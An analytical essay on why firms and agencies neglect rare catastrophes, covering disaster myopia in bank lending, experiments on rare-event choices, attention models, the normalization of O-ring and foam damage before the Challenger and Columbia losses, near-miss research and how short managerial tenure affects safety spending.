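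### Precursors, pooled records and premiums

Like a society, a firm may be able to see its risk of a catastrophe, for example by counting the smaller events that come before one. Suppose a plant has 20 gas releases a year, and one release in 20,000 leads to a disaster. Its yearly chance of a disaster is then 1 in 1,000. Managers can't observe that chance directly, but they can count the releases. If better maintenance cuts the releases to 10 a year, managers will see the improvement within a year or two. The chance of a disaster will also have halved, provided the remaining releases are no more dangerous than the old ones. Hopkins and Maslen suggest such a count for Texas City, which had many dangerous gas releases each year.

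This is real feedback, but it covers only part of the problem. A blast wall or an automatic shutdown system acts after a release, so it changes the 1 in 20,000 figure but not the number of releases. It's also hard to know which small events matter. Investigators can nearly always find precursors after an explosion, but these are informative only if plants that did not explode had fewer of them. People can manipulate a count of releases that determines their bonus, just as they can manipulate a count of injuries. Small events also help only if people treat them as warnings, and experiments suggest that people often take a near miss as a sign that all is well.

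Another way is to pool the records of many sites. At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a speaker named Orlitsky described predictions of terrorist attacks in some 12,000 cities from 1992 to 2010. The predictions, which included cities with few or no attacks in a given year, matched the actual numbers well. Firms could pool the records of hazardous plants in a similar way. A thousand plants, each with a true accident risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, would have about 50 accidents over 50 years, enough to estimate the average risk to within roughly 30 percent.

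An average across plants is useful for correcting the belief that the risk is zero, but less useful to a manager who thinks, rightly or wrongly, that their plant is better than most. Even with pooled data, it takes a long time to find out whether a particular measure works. If half of the 1,000 plants adopted one that halved the risk, then after 25 years the adopters would have had about 6 accidents and the others about 12, a difference that could be due to chance alone. Some industries also have little data to pool. Five firms that have each operated for ten years have 50 firm-years between them, and if none has had an accident, the rule of three gives the same 6 percent limit as for a single old plant.

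Insurance could turn a pooled estimate into a figure that managers see every year. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* argues that insuring scientific laboratories would give insurers a profit motive to estimate the risk accurately and give laboratories a reason to adopt safer equipment if it lowered their premiums. At the plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident, an insurer covering the whole loss could cut the premium by as much as $5 million a year in return for the $3 million measure, and the manager would see the saving in the next budget. But insurers have the same sparse records as everyone else, and until September 2001 most American commercial insurers charged nothing extra to cover terrorism.

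## Why do decision-makers come to treat a long-absent disaster as impossible?

Even 50 years without an accident may justify lowering a plant's estimated risk only slightly. People with disaster myopia lower their estimate much further and eventually act as though the accident cannot happen.

### Two rules of thumb

Guttentag and Herring proposed that bankers assign a lower probability to a rare shock the longer it has been since the last one, and that at some point they treat the probability as zero. They attributed this to two rules of thumb.

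The availability heuristic, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Recent examples come to mind more easily than old ones, so a disaster seems less likely with each year without one, even if the hazard hasn't changed. Managers also use the threshold heuristic to save attention. Once a probability seems low enough, they stop thinking about it and treat it as zero.

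The second step, treating a small chance as zero, greatly affects spending. A manager who puts the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true figure, should still pay up to $500,000 a year to halve it, but one who has rounded the chance down to zero will pay nothing. Guttentag and Herring expected firms that treat the chance as zero to let their exposure grow and their defenses shrink, so that they are most vulnerable when the last shock is furthest in the past.

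They conceded in a footnote that rational updating leads to the same behavior when shocks are very far apart. A falling estimate is therefore a sign of myopia only if it falls further than the evidence justifies. They also drew their support for the two heuristics from research on individuals, including a survey of 3,000 homeowners about flood and earthquake insurance.

The history of foreign lending fits the hypothesis. Of about 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments during the decade. By 1937, 84 percent of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were at least partly in default. When banks began lending heavily abroad in the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered the defaults had left the business. Those who knew the history could easily dismiss it, because the world economy had changed and the International Monetary Fund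 now existed.

Interest rates give some indication of how likely lenders thought default was. Guttentag and Herring cite a study of five Latin American countries that later had trouble paying. Between 1976 and 1980, the chance of default implied by interest rates fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, and rose significantly only for Venezuela. Guttentag and Herring thought the true chance was, if anything, rising. By the time the debt crisis broke out in August 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their entire equity to five countries in difficulty.

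Banks also had little reason to investigate the probability of a crisis. They made short loans and expected to stop renewing them if a country got into trouble. A single well-informed bank can escape this way, but a country in trouble cannot repay all its lenders at once. Banks kept making new short-term loans even when warning signs appeared before 1982. Guttentag and Herring attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the tendency to ignore or explain away information that casts doubt on one's past decisions.

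### Why competition may not correct the mistake

Guttentag and Herring argued that when shocks are rare, competition may remove prudent firms rather than those that underestimate the risk. A bank that ignores a shock completely may survive for decades. A prudent bank has to charge borrowers extra to build up a reserve, so it loses business to banks that don't.

The same could happen to two firms with plants like the one with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion accident. Suppose each firm would have to pay for all the harm, and only one spends $3 million a year on the measure that halves the chance. That firm is $2 million a year better off on average. But its rival has a 98 percent chance of going 20 years without an accident, and by then it will have saved $60 million, which it can use to cut prices or expand. Accidents eliminate only about one careless firm in 1,000 each year, while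 all the careful firms have higher costs.

Bankers noticed this pressure. In a survey that Guttentag and Herring cite, 70 percent of respondents said that aggressive pricing by lenders trying to enter new markets was a very important cause of shrinking interest margins. Banks also had a reason to do what their competitors did, since a government is more likely to step in when many banks are in trouble than when only one is.

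The argument is probably weaker for heavy industry. Guttentag and Herring described a market with negligible barriers to entry, where an average of 66 institutions a year made their first international loans between 1973 and 1980. Opening a refinery is much harder, so a careful refiner may be able to bear higher costs for longer. A regulator can also require every firm to take the same measure, as Texas eventually did with winterizing. The argument could apply to AI developers if careful ones lose customers to less careful rivals.

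Competition also makes it harder to tell what managers believe. A banker who knows the true chance of a default may have to charge the same interest rate as one who thinks the chance is zero. Low interest rates before a crisis are therefore consistent with disaster myopia but don't prove it.

### Looking for disaster myopia in bank accounts

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tested the hypothesis on 7,360 banks in 151 countries, with data from 2002 to 2009. If banks were myopic, they should have taken more and more risk as earlier crises receded, then cut back after the 2007-2008 crisis. Cornand and Gimet measured risk-taking by the ratio of a bank's liquid assets to its long-term liabilities, an indicator of the mismatch between how soon the bank must repay its lenders and how long its money is tied up.

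By this measure, risk-taking rose from the middle of the decade until 2007 and fell in 2008 and 2009. It was also higher when economies were growing strongly and stock markets were calm. Cornand and Gimet concluded that the crisis showed evidence of disaster myopia.

The pattern fits, but it is weak evidence because banks' accounts don't show what the banks believed. A bank that saw the danger but expected a government rescue might have behaved the same way. The data also cover only one crisis, and the measure is ambiguous. It rises when a bank replaces long-term funding with short-term funding, which makes the bank more vulnerable, but also when the bank holds more liquid assets, which would usually make it safer.

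Cornand and Gimet also report an argument by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, that shows how an organization could become myopic even if nobody's memory faded. Banks had built risk models that needed a lot of detailed data, and they took it from the unusually calm decade before the crisis. Haldane estimated that this would have made the price of insurance against any fall in British shares about 45 percent too low, and the price of insurance that paid out only if shares fell by more than half nearly 90 percent too low. The error was larger for the more extreme event, and a hazardous plant also has the least data of its own on extreme events.

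### Beliefs after a run of good news

*Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a different psychological theory of financial crises. It argues that people give too much weight to whichever outcome recent news has made more likely, and too little to the others. In this theory, the run of good news since the last disaster matters more than the time that has passed.

Suppose an investor initially thinks a mortgage has a 30 percent chance of a loss. In the model, two pieces of good news should lower that chance to 10 percent. But the investor also multiplies the odds of a loss by a factor δ, which is 1 for a rational person and 0 for someone who thinks only of the outcome that the news made more likely. If δ is 0.1, the investor puts the chance of a loss at about 1 percent.

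A 10 percent chance is not especially low, so the theory can explain why people neglect fairly likely losses as well as very unlikely ones. It also predicts that, with δ close to 0, the same investor would dismiss bad news as an aberration until it made up more than a tenth of later news, and would then switch to expecting a loss. Gennaioli and his colleagues suggest this is why investors dismissed the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 and panicked only after another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt later that year.

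This theory comes with examples but no test of what investors believed. It also suits markets in which news arrives constantly, whereas one more day without an explosion at a plant is hardly news. Still, managers may well take a year of good production and low injury rates as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Learning from experience and from descriptions

Laboratory experiments can show more directly whether a lack of bad experiences changes people's choices. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Israel each faced three out of six choices between pairs of gambles.

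Half the students read a description of the two gambles' possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. Each press drew one payoff from the gamble behind that button, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real. Payoffs were in points worth two cents each.

| Gamble with the better average result | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading | Chose it after sampling |
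|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every case, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted. The third row is closest to a decision about prevention, because the certain loss of 3 resembles the price of a safety measure. That loss is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read about the gamble, 64 percent accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who sampled.

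Much of this difference came from small samples. The median student made only 15 draws per choice, and on average 78 percent of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability predicts. This is expected with so few draws. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent event, about 392 will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it more than the expected two times. In the third row, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected went on to gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

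The order of the draws also seems to have mattered. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. This finding is the closest to the availability heuristic, since it suggests that people give recent experience extra weight. The effect of small samples is different, because a student who has never seen the loss of 32 doesn't know that it exists, whereas a refinery manager knows that refineries can explode.

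The gambles had small stakes, and their rare events had probabilities of 2.5 to 20 percent, so even the rarest was 25 times as likely as the plant's 1-in-1,000 accident. Unlike the participants, a manager also cannot see more outcomes by pressing a button. The problem of small samples should be worse at a plant, where most managers will never see a catastrophe, but the experiment cannot show how strongly people react to events that rare.

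The students who read descriptions instead chose as if rare events were more likely than they are, a common finding in research on described gambles. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while a doctor has given it many times and probably never seen a seizure follow.

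A hazardous firm has both kinds of information, because its engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion and its managers can remember 30 years without one. If the managers rely on the engineers' estimate, they might even spend too much on prevention. The experiment tested the two kinds of information separately, so it doesn't show which has more influence on a manager who has both.

### Executives who lived through a disaster

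If personal experience of disasters affects decisions, executives who have lived through one might run their firms differently. Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces* describes a study of over 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. The researchers matched where each executive had lived between the ages of 5 and 15 to county records of natural disasters. They counted executives in the top tenth for economic damage as having lived through a disaster, according to their article in Claims Journal.

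Companies run by these executives reported about 24 percent fewer workplace injuries per hour worked than comparable companies. The researchers controlled for factors such as firm size, industry and financial pressure. The link was stronger where the chief executive had more power over the board, which makes sense if the executive's own views were the cause.

The finding is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about disaster myopia. The study counted everyday injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The researchers also found evidence that the executives were not simply more risk-averse. They think a childhood disaster may make people more empathetic and more willing to protect workers, which is different from making them think disasters are more likely. Boards choose their chief executives, so safer companies may also have been more likely to hire people with this background.

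Living through a disaster may make a manager bolder if the consequences were not too bad. *What Doesn’t Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2016), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of about 1,700 chief executives and the fatal disasters in the counties where they were born. The researchers expected executives who had been through milder disasters to become more comfortable with risk, and those who had been through very deadly ones to become more cautious. The abstract of the full paper reports this pattern in companies' borrowing, cash holdings and acquisitions.

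### Being unprepared without being wrong

People can neglect a rare event even when they know exactly how likely it is. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who must decide in advance what to do in normal times and in a rare event, but whose attention is too limited to think everything through. In the basic model, they know the true probability of each.

In the model, each unit of attention given to a situation cuts the expected loss from bad decisions in that situation to a quarter of what it was. Another unit is therefore worth most where the probability of the situation, multiplied by the loss that bad decisions would still cause in it, is greatest. People shift their attention until the two products are equal. If p is the probability of a situation and L is the loss from bad decisions when it occurs, then

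p(rare) × L(rare) = p(normal) × L(normal).

The rarer an event is, the proportionally larger the loss a rational manager will accept from being badly prepared for it. Suppose an accident is 1,000 times less likely than a normal year, and bad decisions cost a plant $50,000 in a normal year. The manager would then leave the plant so unprepared that bad decisions would add $50 million to the cost of an accident.

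This remains true if the same mistake does more damage in an accident than in normal times. If it does 1,000 times as much damage, the manager splits attention equally between the two, but the loss from poor preparation is still 1,000 times larger in the accident. If it does no more damage in the accident, a manager with fewer than about five units of attention gives the accident none. The manager then behaves like someone using the threshold heuristic, but without believing that the probability of an accident is zero.

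Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that thinking about normal times does little to prepare people for a rare event unless the two call for very similar actions. If the correlation between the right actions in the two situations is 0.5, knowing exactly what to do in normal times removes only a quarter of the uncertainty about what to do in the rare event.

Limited liability makes the neglect worse. If a plant's owners can lose at most $2 billion, an emergency plan that cuts the harm from an accident from $10 billion to $6 billion saves them nothing, while better decisions in normal times still save them money. In the model, limited liability can shift attention away from the rare event even if the same cap applies in normal times. People are less prepared for the rare event, so their losses in it are more likely to exceed the cap, and thinking carefully about it is less likely to benefit them.

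In the basic model without limited liability, people divide their attention in the way that is also best for society. A firm in this model may look badly unprepared after an accident even though it did not underinvest, because thinking more about the accident would have led to worse decisions in all the years without one. When limited liability lets owners leave some of the loss to others, society would be better off if the owners thought more about the rare event.

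In *Lack of preparation for rare events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) call people "consciously unprepared" if they know a disaster is possible but have not prepared for it. Their example of Lehman Brothers shows how this differs from disaster myopia. Before August 2007, the price of insurance against a Lehman default implied a probability of about 0.2 percent. From then until the bankruptcy in September 2008, the average was about 3 percent. Investors therefore treated a default as unlikely but not impossible. Yet when officials and bankers met on the weekend before the bankruptcy, they spent almost the entire meeting planning a sale of Lehman and little on what to do if no sale was possible. This is one case, and market prices do not show what the officials believed.

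A manager who already knows the risk but has never had time to plan for the accident needs a reason to spend time on it, such as a compulsory emergency drill. A better estimate of the risk won't help that manager.

The model explains a missing emergency plan better than a missing blast wall, because it assumes that acting well costs almost nothing once people have worked out what to do. Many safety measures are expensive even when everyone knows they would work. The model also treats total attention as fixed, which is reasonable for one busy executive, but a refinery can hire an engineer to think about explosions full-time.

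## How do warning signs come to be accepted as normal?

An organization can employ engineers to think about an accident full-time and still fail to prevent it. Engineers at the US space agency NASA and one of its contractors worried about the seals on the space shuttle's boosters for more than eight years. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed, destroying the shuttle *Challenger* and killing its crew of seven. By then, people in both organizations had seen damage to the seals on many flights, measured it, discussed it at formal reviews and classified it as acceptable.

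The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Deviance here means a departure from the organization's own standard, such as burns on a part that its designers expected to stay cool. People examine the departure, find a reason to accept it, and then judge the next one by what they have already accepted.

Disaster myopia develops when nothing goes wrong for a long time, while normalization of deviance develops as warning signs keep appearing. A warning sign should make a myopic banker more worried, because it brings the forgotten shock back to mind. But in an organization that is normalizing a problem, each sign that passes without harm makes the next one less worrying, so people can grow more confident while the problem gets worse.

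### Challenger's O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

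In 1977 a test showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joints open, although the designers had expected it to close them. That October, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called for a redesign. In January 1979 they described Thiokol's view of the joint as "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened and kept the design. The two sides had still not settled the question when *Challenger* flew.

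| Flight | Standard beforehand | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | No damage | A main ring burned to a depth of 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| 10th, February 1984 | No damage | Two main rings burned | Headquarters accepted some erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 15th, January 1985 | At most 0.090 inches | Soot behind main rings, and heat effects on a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
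| 17th, April 1985 | At most 0.090 inches | A main ring burned to 0.171 inches without ever sealing, and its backup to 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

Managers gave a reason for each of these decisions from 1984 onward. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. These figures replaced a standard of no damage with a numerical limit and a margin of about 5 percent. When damage on the 17th flight exceeded the limit, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, attributed it to a leak test that had failed to detect a bad seal. From then on, he had technicians test that joint at a higher pressure.

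The leak test contributed to the problem, because technicians pumped air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rubber. By the tenth flight, NASA had raised the test pressure for the joints between segments. Inspectors found heat damage or traces of hot gas at the rings on two of the first nine flights (the fourth flight's boosters sank and couldn't be inspected) and on 12 of the next 15. Both organizations knew the test made holes in the putty, but they wanted to be sure the rings were seated properly.

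NASA had also accepted the lack of a reliable backup. Marshall concluded from new tests in the summer of 1982 that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. That December it reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Shuttle rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. The official who signed it recalled that people in the program thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Managers still counted on the second ring, and in 1985 they cited it as a reason to accept damage to the first.

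Vaughan's book describes a cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then became a reason to accept the next sign. These returns were weak evidence of safety. Even after 14 damaged flights without a disaster, the chance of disaster on each damaged flight could still have been as high as about 19 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

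### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. The coldest previous launch was the 15th flight, when the rubber O-rings were at 53°F. *Challenger*'s would be at about 31°F. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In tests the previous year, a compressed O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

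At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol told NASA managers its concerns by telephone and recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Someone pointed out that the 22nd flight had also left soot behind a ring, at 75°F. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern. Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning, and his colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. The Rogers Commission later took testimony from most of the main participants.

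Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

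Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove instead that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. One would expect this reversal after years of normalization, because flying with damaged O-rings had become the usual practice and the people who wanted to stop had to justify stopping.

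Their case was stronger than they realized. The group looked only at flights with damage to the joints between segments, and those flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, damage occurred on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. All four came after the increase in leak-test pressure, which might explain some of the damage. But even among the 15 flights since that change, the same result would occur by chance only about once in 90 times.

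### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall. After years of research, Vaughan found that nobody broke any rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's summary of her book. She rejected a common account that goes further than the Commission did and holds that managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives.

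Vaughan also thinks schedule pressure mattered a great deal, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. In *Changing NASA* (Vaughan, 2006), she argues that tight budgets and ambitious goals had turned NASA's technical culture into a "culture of production", and that over years this pressure changed what people considered safe enough. According to the gambling account, managers thought the launch was dangerous but went ahead to avoid the consequences of a delay.

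The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at how the same managers treated dangers they did recognize. If they had been willing to risk lives to keep the schedule, we would expect them to have taken chances with those dangers too. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix problems it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It had also called off *Challenger*'s launch on January 27 because of high crosswinds, hours before the argument about the O-rings. Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, which for him meant conditions within the range of past experience.

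Some evidence suggests instead that managers recognized the danger. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund, one of the managers who later recommended launching, in writing that if the nozzle joint's April failure recurred in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether that joint held, and people could die. Thiokol also had a commercial reason to please NASA, which Boisjoly had said might give the contract to a competitor. Mulloy admitted saying something to the effect that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April. That remark fits either account, since a manager who saw no danger would also object to a three-month delay.

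Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is too generous. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall did not do so for the constraint of July 1985. Normalization is still the better explanation for why the shuttle kept flying from 1981 to 1985, but it explains less about Thiokol's decision the night before the launch. Thiokol had already judged the launch unsafe, and it changed its mind within a few hours, after NASA, its customer, made its displeasure clear.

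### Columbia

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that it may have done so on every mission. Foam had come off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

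The Board found that NASA managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights, and that the organization tolerated them without sufficient engineering justification. At a press conference a few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager doubted that foam had caused the crash and said, "We were comfortable with it." The program was also under pressure again. Its budget and workforce had both shrunk by more than 40 percent in a decade, and managers were working toward a fixed launch date in February 2004 for a section of the International Space Station.

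NASA came to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years, but it had expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles since the design stage and had budgeted for it. When the first flight came back in 1981 with damage from foam, NASA therefore already had a category for the problem. Vaughan also found no series of memos raising concerns about foam like the one about O-rings, which makes it harder to argue that managers had knowingly gambled for years.

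The case shows that the pattern can recur, but it is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Board's staff and wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents. Both accidents also happened at the same agency, which had no shareholders and depended on Congress for its budget.

### Near misses as successes

Experiments suggest that people outside NASA also find reassurance in events that nearly ended badly. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants evaluated project managers whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager with the near miss as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one who failed, although only luck separated the near miss from a failure.

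In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants made the choices themselves. Two groups received the same data about failures, but one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to underestimate the chance of failure and choose riskier options. Some reassurance can be reasonable when a system has survived several near misses, but these participants were more reassured than the data justified.

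The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people with varying experience of hazards to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, or operate an oil rig with a storm approaching. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

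Suppose gas leaks at a refinery and disperses without igniting. An accurate report could make the plant sound resilient by saying that the ventilation cleared the gas within ten minutes, or vulnerable by adding that a welder had been working at the same spot until shortly before the leak.

Engineers and managers disagreed in this way about the shuttle's 17th flight. Boisjoly saw that a main ring had never sealed, and concluded that a similar failure in another joint could kill the crew. Mulloy also took the failure seriously at first, which is why he imposed the launch constraint. But he had a specific explanation and a remedy for that joint, and the backup ring had held. People probably find a near miss more reassuring when they can attribute the outcome to a defense that worked, even if nobody knows how close that defense came to failing.

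Details that make a near miss alarming can also disappear as reports move upward. After the 15th flight, Boisjoly inspected the hardware and found grease that was "jet black" with soot. Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis that identified cold as a factor. The version that reached headquarters was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

The experiments measure individuals' decisions about imagined situations over a short time, so they cannot show how strong the effect is in an organization over several years. The effect may also not be universal. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses affected how much insurance people supplied and demanded when they were uncertain about what others would do, but did not change individuals' own evaluations.

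### Is the label only hindsight?

Most accepted anomalies never cause an accident. Vaughan points out that the shuttle had problems with many parts on every mission, so accepting them was routine, and she warns against judging the decisions by what happened later. Like other precursors, documents accepting an anomaly that went on to cause an accident don't show that managers were wrong to accept it, because investigators would find much the same documents for harmless anomalies.

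A fairer test would look at how Thiokol and NASA accepted the O-ring problem. When Thiokol once found a loose bolt on a recovered booster, it changed its procedures and engineering, checked that the changes worked, and could then close the problem. In December 1985, while the company was still looking for a solution to the O-ring problem, a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked his project director to have it closed, and the director sent the request on to NASA. Russell told the Rogers Commission that he did this "because I was asked to do it."

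Another check is how managers respond when their reason for accepting a problem turns out to be wrong. NASA kept flying the shuttle with damaged rings because of a calculation that they could not lose more than 0.090 inches. On the April 1985 flight, one lost 0.171 inches. Managers explained the result and continued to rely on similar calculations for other joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why a failed analysis of one joint had not made them suspect the analysis of the others. Anyone at NASA who knew both figures could have asked that in July 1985, without knowing what would happen to *Challenger*.

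This test works less well for *Columbia*, because NASA had treated foam damage as a maintenance issue from the start and did not rely on a similar numerical limit that a flight could exceed. The test also detects poor reasoning, which is common and often harmless. To find out how often normalization leads to an accident, researchers would have to trace problems that did no harm as thoroughly as investigators traced these two.

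### Stopping work and paying for repairs

Normalization first affects operating decisions, such as whether to launch a shuttle or keep a plant running with a fault. Stopping is a form of prevention, and it costs money even if it doesn't appear in any safety budget. Suppose the plant with the 1-in-1,000 risk has bought the $3 million measure that halves that risk, and then a broken alarm stops the measure from working. Repairing the alarm means shutting the plant for two days and losing $1 million of output.

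Without the alarm, the expected loss is $5 million a year higher, or about $14,000 a day. Running for one more day therefore seems much cheaper than shutting down. If the plant will close for planned maintenance in a month anyway, it makes sense to wait, because waiting adds only about $400,000 to the expected loss. After 73 days, however, the added expected loss exceeds the cost of the repair. A manager who asks each morning whether the plant can safely run for one more day may never notice that the total has grown this large. Marshall waived its launch constraint one flight at a time in much the same way.

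Once people consider a problem acceptable, fixing it doesn't seem worth much money. In August 1985 Thiokol sent NASA 43 possible designs for the joints between segments, and one of its supervisors recommended thicker shims and larger O-rings as simple short-term measures. But only eight to ten engineers were committed to solving the problem, and others in the company resisted their requests for help. One manager began his October report on the effort with "HELP!"

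A larger safety budget might not have changed this while managers still believed the shuttle was safe to fly. At Marshall, Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. Requiring someone with no responsibility for the launch schedule to approve each waiver would have cost very little.

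## When does a manager's short tenure reduce spending on safety?

A manager can recognize a danger, never get used to it, and still leave it for the next person to deal with. This is tempting when the managerial horizon, the period over which a manager personally gains or loses from a decision, ends with the current job. The argument that short tenure reduces spending on safety has three premises:

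1. The manager bears the cost of prevention now, because it lowers the results that determine this year's bonus and the next promotion.
2. The accident, if it happens, will probably happen under a successor.
3. The firm does not reach back and cut the pay of a manager who has already left.

The second premise is nearly always true of rare accidents. Someone who spends five years managing the plant with the 1-in-1,000 yearly risk has a 99.5 percent chance of leaving before an accident happens. But the three premises don't quite prove the conclusion, which also depends on when a safety measure costs money and when it starts to protect people.

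### Costs that come before the protection

Short tenure alone does not reduce spending on safety when a measure's cost and protection fall in the same year. If the firm holds managers responsible for the expected harm in each year they serve, a measure that costs $3 million and avoids $5 million of expected harm each year is worth buying whether they stay one year or 20, because a shorter stay reduces the costs and the benefits in the same proportion.

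Suppose a plant could install a $60 million safety system that lasts 20 years and avoids $5 million of expected harm a year. Without discounting, the system pays for itself after 12 years and avoids $100 million of expected harm in all. A manager who leaves five years after it is installed sees only $25 million of that benefit. The benefit a manager sees depends on their time left in the job, so one with a year to go sees only $5 million, however long they have already served.

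Owners who discount future benefits at more than about 5.4 percent a year would also refuse the safety spending, so a manager's refusal doesn't prove that the manager was thinking only of the next five years.

The firm's accounting also affects whether a manager spends on safety. Companies usually spread the cost of equipment over its working life when they calculate profit, so a $60 million system that lasts 20 years reduces profit by $3 million a year. A manager whose bonus depends on that profit may be happy to buy the system, while one who must pay for it from a fixed cash budget may not. Spreading the cost helps less with inspections, training and routine repairs, because companies generally charge these to the year in which they do the work.

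Maintenance poses a further problem because damage accumulates. Suppose that skipping $3 million of work on the plant's pipes does no harm this year but raises the chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000 in every later year, which adds $1 million a year to the expected loss. A manager who skips the work in the first of five years bears $4 million of extra expected loss before leaving, more than the $3 million saved. In the second year, the saving and the extra loss are equal. From the third year on, the saving is larger, and in the last year the manager bears none of the extra loss.

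| Spending | Manager pays in five years | Harm avoided before the manager leaves | Firm pays in 20 years | Harm avoided in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million every year | $15 million | $25 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| $60 million at the start | $60 million | $25 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| $3 million of maintenance in the manager's last year | $3 million | $0 | $3 million | $15 million |

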